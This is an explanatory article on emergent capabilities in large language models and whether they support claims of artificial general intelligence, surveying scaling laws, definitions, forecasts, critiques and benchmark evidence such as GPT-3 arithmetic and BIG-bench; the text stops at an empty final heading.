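# Emergent capabilities in large models as a basis for claims about artificial general intelligence

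## What do "emergent capability" and "artificial general intelligence" mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an emergent capability is usually an ability that large models have and smaller models of the same kind lack. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability. Researchers began to connect the two in the early 2020s, when developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, found that their biggest models could do arithmetic, translate and write computer code although nobody had programmed those skills. Some researchers concluded that still larger models would become generally intelligent, and others that existing models already were. The strength of either inference depends partly on definitions, since both "emergent" and "AGI" have several meanings.

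### How developers train a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. In training, a program feeds the network text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody types in facts or rules of grammar. An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes the finished model's capabilities as "discovered, not designed". Before release, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, a stage called post-training.

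The loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of text that it has not seen before. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of roughly 10.8.

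Developers can lower the loss by using more parameters, more text or more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and calculating the corrections takes about four more operations. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

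The same researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. A formula that describes such a curve is a scaling law. Theirs for model size, when neither data nor training time holds the model back, is

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. This is a power law: multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Going from 100 million parameters to one billion takes the loss from 2.83 to 2.38, which means that the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 6% to about 9%. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take some nine thousand times as many. So the returns are dependable but small, and each further gain of the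 same proportion costs a multiple of the last.

The curve cannot continue to zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore includes a minimum loss in the law. It also treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between ranges of scale. CSET notes that later work has replaced the exact 2020 trend, but that the general idea still holds.

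A more serious limitation for the question of general intelligence is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not measure whether a model can add three-digit numbers or follow a legal argument. Models with lower loss tend to be better at most tasks, but progress on any single task can be much more uneven than the smooth loss curve, and this unevenness first led to talk of emergence.

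### Three uses of "emergent"

The term "emergent" came to AI from the study of complex systems, and most accounts trace it to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large systems behave. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". For example, the ammonia molecule, a pyramid of four atoms, turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. A sugar molecule has around 40 atoms and obeys the same quantum mechanics, but it never does this. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the idea from Anderson to John Hopfield, who suggested in 1982 that useful computation could arise in the same way from many simple artificial neurons acting together.

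In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) applied Anderson's idea to the growth of AI models and defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". The change did not have to be abrupt; he reserved the term "phase transition" for abrupt cases. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) soon blurred that distinction in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They adapted the definition to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and had in mind abilities that appear suddenly.

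An ability is emergent in the sense of *sudden appearance* when scores stay near chance over a range of model sizes and then climb steeply. According to Berti and colleagues, this is now the most common meaning in the research literature. The evidence is a curve of scores against scale. CSET points out that Wei and colleagues' formal definition would also fit a slow and steady gain, which they did not mean to include, so readers have to infer that the gain must be sudden.

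Other writers use "emergent" for an *untrained ability*, one that a model shows although nobody trained it for that task in particular. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, list this among several definitions. The usual example is few-shot learning in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When a user put a few solved examples of a new task into the prompt, the model could often solve the next one with no change to its parameters. Researchers now call this in-context learning. The untrained-ability definition depends on the training data rather than the model's size, and because that data runs to billions of tokens, it is hard to be sure that it contained nothing like the task. Rogers and Luccioni also record a looser version, which counts an ability as emergent even if the model did train for it, provided that the developers were unaware of this.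 Emergence would then depend on what the developers knew. CSET describes an even broader usage, in which everything a neural network can do is emergent because people design only its architecture and training procedure. Under that usage the word excludes nothing a network can do, so no conclusion about general intelligence could rest on it.

The third use refers to new *internal structure* that forms inside the network, such as a model of the world that the training text describes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish these three uses in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They would keep the word "emergence" for cases where a compact internal description of this kind explains the performance.

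Their example of internal structure also shows how much the meanings can differ. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves made illegal choices in only 0.02% of cases when tested on the full range of games.

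The researchers then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained copy of the model. Othello-GPT had formed something like a picture of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later reported similar results for seven other language models.

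The network's picture of the board is emergent in the sense of internal structure. It did not appear suddenly with scale, since, as Krakauer and colleagues observe, the experiment involved no scaling. Legal play is not an untrained ability either, because the network was trained to predict the next move. Arithmetic in large language models is nearly the opposite case. Three-digit addition seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, and nobody had trained them specifically to do it, but a steep rise in test scores doesn't show what changed inside them, if anything did.

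### Four definitions of AGI

The term AGI is older than language models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, credits its first use to Mark Gubrud in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Many definitions have followed, and much of the current debate uses four of them.

OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms. Its charter, which the evaluation group METR dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without constant direction. It could still qualify with large gaps in its abilities, as long as little paid work required the missing ones. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI's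 chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 dwell less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power.

In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI rather than a single threshold. It grades systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the performance grades, an "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To earn a grade, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, but physical tasks are not required. Morris and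 colleagues rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may be referring to different levels on this scale.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as the Free Press Journal reported in "'It's Soon'" (October 2026). Burnell and colleagues develop a similar standard. They divide human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would test a system on each and compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Excellence in one faculty does not make up for weakness in another, because a system with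 any serious weakness will probably fail at some real tasks that most people manage. For a system with uneven abilities, this standard is much harder to meet than OpenAI's, though it is easier in one respect, because it does not require the system to outperform people.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by counting skills. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it had built in, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is only the output of that process. If two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally strong, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's measure. Chollet warns that with unlimited experience a system can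 become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still generalise poorly. Language models train on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so under this definition a long list of abilities is weak evidence of intelligence until someone has established what the training data contained.

### Why generality is not the same as performance

*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) shows that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions by comparing a pocket calculator with the earliest large language models. The calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the models wrote clumsily but would attempt almost any task a user could put into words. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated leading players of the board game Go, is another example. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025)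 notes that it is a "virtuoso" but narrow system under DeepMind's levels.

The distinction between performance and breadth matters for emergent capabilities because evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of the other. A model that goes from good to superb at mathematics has improved its performance but not its breadth. A model becomes broader when it begins to handle a kind of task it couldn't handle before, even if it does so badly.

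In practice, however, performance and generality are not entirely independent. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes DeepMind's definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so lowering the target makes the same system more general. The choice of tasks also affects how general a system appears. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming AGI often picks the set. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that DeepMind's scheme grades performance finely but allows only two values for generality, narrow and general. They prefer five degrees, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

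Popular usage conflates the dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. He thinks AGI arrived several years ago, with the first models that had a command of language, whereas Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. Amid this disagreement, OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

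### The objection that the term is too vague

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender see such disagreement as a reason to distrust the term itself. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that "AGI" has no precise meaning and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to exist. They add that organisations tend to define it in ways that suit their finances. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is trying to build AGI, has said that he has no one-sentence definition of it. A leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft did contain a precise test, which was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

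The profit test supports much of their case. A narrow product with enough customers could pass it and count as AGI under the agreement, yet fall short of what DeepMind, Hassabis or Chollet mean by general intelligence. If a company announces AGI without defining it, no result could prove the claim wrong. The objection is weaker against a claim that specifies tasks and a threshold, such as the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. People may still dispute whether that level should be called AGI, but they can test whether a system has reached it.

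## How does the argument from emergent capabilities to general intelligence run?

People who treat emergent capabilities as evidence for AGI seldom set out every step of their reasoning. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Larger models have capabilities that smaller ones lack.
2. Nobody trained the models for these capabilities individually.
3. The capabilities come from changes inside the network that carry over to new tasks.
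4. More scale will bring the capabilities that are still missing.
5. Together, these capabilities will amount to general intelligence.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, comes close to three of these premises in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, though he draws no conclusion about AGI. He writes that large models have abilities that small ones lack, that their trainers never specified these abilities, and that further scaling should bring more of them. The last claim is weaker than premise 4, because a model could keep gaining new abilities without ever gaining the missing ones that general intelligence requires.

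Those who do draw a conclusion about general intelligence argue in two main ways. In the forecasting version, they reason that because scale has brought new capabilities, more scale will bring general intelligence. This version depends on past gains (premise 1), the prediction that growth will supply the remaining capabilities (premise 4) and the claim that the result will be general intelligence (premise 5). It also relies on capabilities carrying over to new tasks, since gains on unrelated tasks would be weak evidence about tasks of another kind. It could hold without premise 2 if developers can train models for whatever scale alone does not bring.

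The diagnostic version is the argument that capabilities a model was not individually trained for show that it is already generally intelligent. This requires premises 2 and 3, and a form of premise 5 that applies to present models. It does not depend on what smaller models could do or what larger ones might do, so someone could make the same argument if only one language model had ever existed.

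### Forecasts from scale

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence that scale might be enough for AGI. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design. Gwern had expected the gains from added size to shrink by about 100 billion parameters, but the loss kept falling along the predicted curve. GPT-3 was also capable of in-context learning, which nobody had designed it to do.

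Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems. Gwern attributes a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind, which is that AGI will need very large networks, but researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

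Gwern's essay also offers a conjecture about why better prediction might produce skills that carry over to new tasks. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so at first memorising sums is the more compact way to predict them. But the internet contains far more sums than any network can store. With enough data, the general procedure predicts better and takes less room, so training comes to favour it. Only research on how networks work internally can confirm this conjecture.

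Gwern then argues that the last improvements in prediction demand the most intelligence. The essay measures loss in bits per character, and random guessing gives a loss of 8. Learning how common each letter is lowers the loss to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Later improvements lower the average loss very little, even when they matter a great deal to a reader. For example, anyone would notice a wrong pronoun, but a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" in a sentence of about 70 characters adds only one bit to its total loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character. People achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern put the gap between models and people at more than 0.4. To close it, a model would have to get right everything that models still got wrong, including cause and effect and what other people intend.

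Gwern asks how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it predicted text as well as a person. This does not show that training can produce such a model, and Gwern had long doubted that it could. The necessary text might not exist, the network design might stop improving, or training might keep adding facts without ever producing reasoning. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that these worries were probably mistaken, but it gave no indication of which capabilities would come next. Gwern calculates that a thousand times more compute would lower GPT-3's loss per token from about 1.73 to 1.24, but says "I don't know" what a model would gain from that. In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern reported that the loss curves still had not bent, which supports the expectation that loss will keep falling. But Premise 4 is about particular capabilities, which nobody can infer from a curve of average loss.

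In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He reaches this forecast by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute for the leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms had added the equivalent of about another half. Together these gains came to 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner compares the resulting change in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore another jump in ability of the same size, to the level of an expert.

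The compute figures are estimates of something measurable, but the step from compute to ability is an analogy. A child's progress through school serves as the scale, and equal multiples of compute are assumed to produce equal advances along it. Nobody has measured how many orders of magnitude separate a good student from a working researcher. Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is highly imperfect. He also gives "large" error bars, mainly because developers may run out of text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, contains about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed, and repeating the same data helps only up to a point.

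Besides scale, Aschenbrenner counts on what he calls "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem in steps or using a computer. He expects models to need a new kind of training for projects that last weeks, because the internet has few records of how someone reasoned through a month of work. So his forecast for this capability, one of the most important still missing, depends on developers finding a method as well as on premise 4.

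Aschenbrenner's forecast does not rely on sudden jumps in capability. In a footnote, he accepts the argument that performance nearly always improves steadily when researchers choose a suitable metric. If that is right, it helps his case, since a steady trend is easier to extend than a series of sudden jumps.

### Claims that general intelligence is already here

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, is the best-known attempt to find general intelligence in a particular model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. According to Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 shows human-level performance* (2023), they found that the model needed no special instructions and that its results on all these tasks were "strikingly close to human-level performance".

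Some of the tests were deliberately odd. WinBuzzer (2023) describes one in which the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs out in a grid on the book, with the laptop on top. In another, they asked for a drawing of a unicorn, which GPT-4 could produce only by writing drawing code. The picture was crude but recognisable. According to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn is. Requests like these are better evidence for premise 3 than exam questions, because the answers are less likely to have been in the training data. But a few striking successes do not show how often the model would fail at similar tasks.

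The researchers limited their claim in the paper, calling GPT-4's abilities "only a first step towards a series of increasingly generally intelligent systems". AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) noted their admission that GPT-4 made things up, struggled with some mathematics and lacked a humanlike pattern of intelligence. AIwire also warned that Microsoft might be biased. The researchers told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and chose the word "sparks" partly to catch the imagination of other researchers. Critics replied that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical world.

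Later that year, Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a bolder claim in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argue that current models have many flaws but have already achieved the most important part of AGI, which is generality. They compare these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards. People now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for any kind of calculation.

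The essay lists five respects in which the models are general. They can discuss any topic that people have written about online and carry out many kinds of task. They can work with images and sound as well as text. They use dozens of languages, and can translate between pairs of languages with no example translations in the training data. They can also follow instructions for a task that is new to them. In one of the essay's examples, a user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters and asks the model for some.

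The ability to follow new instructions matters most to the argument. Earlier systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, did only what their engineers had trained or programmed them to do. A system trained on many tasks was still limited to those tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that in-context learning removes this limit, because a user can ask for anything that words can describe. They see this as a real break between narrow and general intelligence, but they do not think that it appears suddenly as models grow. Like Aschenbrenner, they accept that better metrics show gradual improvement, and they reverse Anderson's slogan by writing that "more is more".

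They also reject the idea that a system must work in a particular way to count as intelligent. If it passes a well-designed test, they say, its construction is irrelevant, and if a system passes that should have failed, the test needs improving. On this view, premise 3 needs only its second half, that the capabilities carry over to new tasks, whatever goes on inside the network. This makes the diagnosis easier to check but also makes it depend heavily on the tests. They also warn that passing a law or medical exam means less for a model than for a person, because developers often tune models closely to the kind of question on the exam.

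In 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because good prediction requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Musser points out that language does not work this way in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning, so what a user can ask of them is open-ended.

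This explains the models' breadth better than their performance, which varies from task to task. The essay's claim is strongest if AGI means doing a wide range of tasks at modest quality. It is much weaker under Burnell and colleagues' standard, which a system fails if it has a single serious weakness. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model helps him work faster but lacks a creative spark. Others side with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* in which four researchers from philosophy, computer science and linguistics conclude that, by reasonable standards, current systems are generally intelligent.

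### Could general intelligence arrive without warning?

A third version of the argument is about safety. It starts from the contrast between loss, which falls smoothly, and performance on individual tasks, which improves unevenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where the average temperature for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Each task is such a small part of what a model can produce that it barely affects the average loss.

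Developers can also fail to notice what an existing model can do. A language model accepts any input, so a capability may stay hidden until someone asks for it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any subject, because GPT-3's other capabilities were still available through it. This kind of surprise does not depend on sudden jumps, since a capability that improved steadily for years would still surprise people if nobody had tested for it.

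Ganguli and colleagues warned about harmful capabilities but did not claim that AGI itself might appear unannounced. The safety version adds that if developers cannot foresee what a larger model will be able to do, they might build a generally intelligent system before they have prepared for one. Gwern drew much the same lesson from GPT-3, writing that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI. The safety version is compatible with the forecasting version, because one can expect more capabilities without knowing which will come next.

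The chance that AGI arrives without warning depends partly on how AGI is defined. If it means competence at most cognitive tasks, as in Morris and colleagues' scale, it is a kind of average across tasks, which is easier to predict than any single capability. Developers who tested their models widely should see it coming. If AGI means having no serious weakness, it arrives with the last missing capability, which could appear abruptly. Dangerous capabilities are a more immediate concern under either definition, because a model can acquire one long before it is general.

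### The objection from narrow progress

Critics of AI forecasts have long argued that progress on particular tasks need not lead towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the opposite assumption the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that AI research has been moving along a single path to true AI, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

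Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies this criticism to more recent systems. Journalists and companies described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Researchers have made similarly confident claims since the field's early decades. In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, makes the same historical point in reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, recalling that Marvin Minsky apparently once thought computer vision could be solved in a summer.

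Past errors are a reason for caution, but the present claim could still be right. Mitchell's more substantial point is that each wave of optimism ran into the same obstacle, the lack of common sense. She defines common sense as basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to apply it in unfamiliar situations. She adds that tests can hide its absence. For example, a model can score well on a benchmark named after reading comprehension by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without learning to understand what it reads.

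The usual reply is that language models were broad from the start. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who observes that earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo were each trained for a particular purpose, but training on language unexpectedly produced something general. GPT-3 could translate, do simple sums and write stories, while Deep Blue could not even play draughts, so the image of the monkey in the tree suits Deep Blue much better than it suits GPT-3.

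That answers the charge of narrowness and much of the objection to the diagnostic version. The forecasting version faces a further objection, because a system can be broad even if improving it further would never produce general intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether it would, partly because of their backgrounds. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel reports that most members of the older AGI research community believe general intelligence differs in kind from narrow AI. People who came to the subject through the recent success of neural networks tend to expect step-by-step improvement to lead to general intelligence.

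Gwern's argument about prediction is the forecasters' best answer because it gives a reason for progress to continue. If a model can predict text perfectly only by knowing that ice cream put in a freezer will not melt, then training on text pushes it towards common sense. However, the argument covers only what helps to predict text, and it leaves open how much data or compute the last improvements would take.

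One can also accept that emergent capabilities are evidence of general intelligence but reject the forecast that scale alone will supply the rest, as Agüera y Arcas does in part. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he recalls trying LaMDA, a Google chatbot, in 2021. It could write a short working program that was not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny, and he concluded that general intelligence from there needed only more scale and some "tweaking." But he also says in the interview that scaling up transformers, the type of network behind current language models, will not by itself solve every problem, such as long-term memory. Models can now take in a text the length of *The Lord of the Rings* at once, which no person can do, and developers had hoped this ability would serve as a memory. Instead, models often do worse as the text gets longer, because they cannot forget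 the parts that no longer apply.

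## Which capabilities appeared suddenly in the first large models?

Premise 1, that larger models have capabilities smaller ones lack, rests mainly on experiments from 2020 to 2022. The models in those experiments are now obsolete, but the idea that capabilities appear at a certain scale began with them.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same basic design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion (GPT-3). They wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. Each prompt contained 50 solved problems followed by a new one, and only the exact answer counted as correct.

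The six smallest models got at most 12% of two-digit additions right. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got just over half right, and GPT-3 got all of them. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10% and GPT-3 scored 80%. GPT-3 solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers by searching its training text for the three-digit test problems in two common written forms. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes typical of calculation, such as forgetting to carry a one. The search would have missed problems laid out in other ways, such as in tables, but its results make it unlikely that GPT-3 had memorised most of the answers.

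Arithmetic was unusual because scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with model size. One puzzle asked the models to recover a word whose letters had been rotated, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". From smallest to largest, the models scored 5%, 9%, 11%, 15%, 17%, 22%, 28% and 38%. Even GPT-3 scored below 1% on another puzzle, which involved reading a word spelled backwards.

### BIG-bench and the 2022 survey

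A much larger set of tests, BIG-bench, followed in 2022. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by a BIG-bench contributor, 450 authors from 132 institutions put together 204 tasks that they believed were beyond the models of the time. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Scores rose gradually on tasks that depended on knowledge or memory, but jumped suddenly on tasks that had several steps or scoring rules that gave no credit for near misses.

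Wei and colleagues surveyed emergent abilities using these and other published results. They looked for tasks on which scores stayed near chance and then jumped, and argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted the jumps. Their main examples came from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

The table gives some of their thresholds and the next smaller model in the same family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, on which guessing scores 25%. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully, and its creators picked questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong.

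| Test | Family | Smallest model above chance | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10²² FLOPs) | 6.7 billion (1.2 × 10²²) |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³) | 13 billion (2.3 × 10²²) |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³) | 13 billion (2.3 × 10²²) |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion (5.0 × 10²³) | 7.1 billion (1.3 × 10²²) |
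| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion (5.0 × 10²³) | 7.1 billion (8.5 × 10²¹) |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion (5.0 × 10²³) | 7.1 billion (1.3 × 10²²) |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴) | 62 billion (2.9 × 10²³) |

Two of the researchers also sorted all 210 tasks then in BIG-bench by hand. They labelled 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent, meaning that performance improved suddenly, and 58 as smoothly improving. On another 45, no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Some of these had results that were too noisy, and on five of them larger models did worse.

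Task type poorly predicted whether scores would jump. Emergent tasks were most frequent in categories such as analogical reasoning and distinguishing word senses, and less frequent in arithmetic than Wei and colleagues had expected. Every model still scored at chance on many of the tasks labelled multi-step. When Google averaged PaLM's scores over 58 BIG-bench tasks, the jumps disappeared. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that each multiplication of model size added roughly the same amount to the average.

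Some techniques for using models also began to work only at a certain scale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes examples with the reasoning written out, so that the model writes out its own steps before it answers. This improved LaMDA's results on mathematical word problems only at about 10²³ training FLOPs (68 billion parameters) and above. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the steps that smaller models wrote as "fluent but illogical", and the technique lowered their scores. The largest PaLM model solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems this way, close to the 60% average of the children the problems were written for.

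Some of these thresholds were much lower. When researchers trained LaMDA models to write out their working for eight-digit additions, the working began to help at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, over a thousand times less compute.

### The Word in Context test

Forecasters have particularly good reason to cite the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and another about a loan. Guessing gets half the answers right. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, even with 32 solved examples in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues found that rewording the question did not produce strong results. BERT-Large, an earlier model with roughly 300 million parameters, scored 69.6% after training on the task.

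Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might be responsible. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it cannot take the second sentence into account while processing the first. BERT is bidirectional, so it can use the text on both sides of each word. This difference might matter for any task that compares two passages, and GPT-3 was also weak at judging whether one sentence implied another. Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3.

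Chinchilla, which had nearly twice GPT-3's training compute, also failed the test. Google then trained the largest version of PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance. PaLM also processes text from left to right, and Narang and Chowdhery call its design a "well-established recipe".

PaLM differed from GPT-3 in more than size. It had a different mix of training text, handled each digit of a number as a separate token and ran parts of each layer in parallel. But all three sizes of PaLM shared these features and trained on the same number of tokens, so size is the most likely explanation for the large improvement Wei and colleagues found between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

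The Word in Context case encourages the forecasting version because a capable team had plausibly attributed a failure to the model's design and proposed a different one, but more scale then produced some success without that change. Before PaLM, a sceptic could have cited the task as one that needed a new idea. PaLM's result lets forecasters argue that today's failures may be just as temporary, and Wei and colleagues call tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

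PaLM's success was modest, however. *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2022) lists PaLM's published scores without solved examples in the prompt as 47% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 59.1% for the largest. The higher score is about nine points above chance and still well below that of BERT-Large, which was trained on the task. PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can do better than guessing, but the design may still have been a handicap, which is closer to what Brown and colleagues had proposed.

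It is also hard to generalise from this case, because one reversal shows that such failures sometimes end, but not how often. If any failure might end at a larger scale, no failure can count against the forecast. Wei and colleagues allowed that some abilities might never appear, especially on tasks far from anything in the training data, and that others might appear but stop improving before they became useful.

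### How exact are the thresholds?

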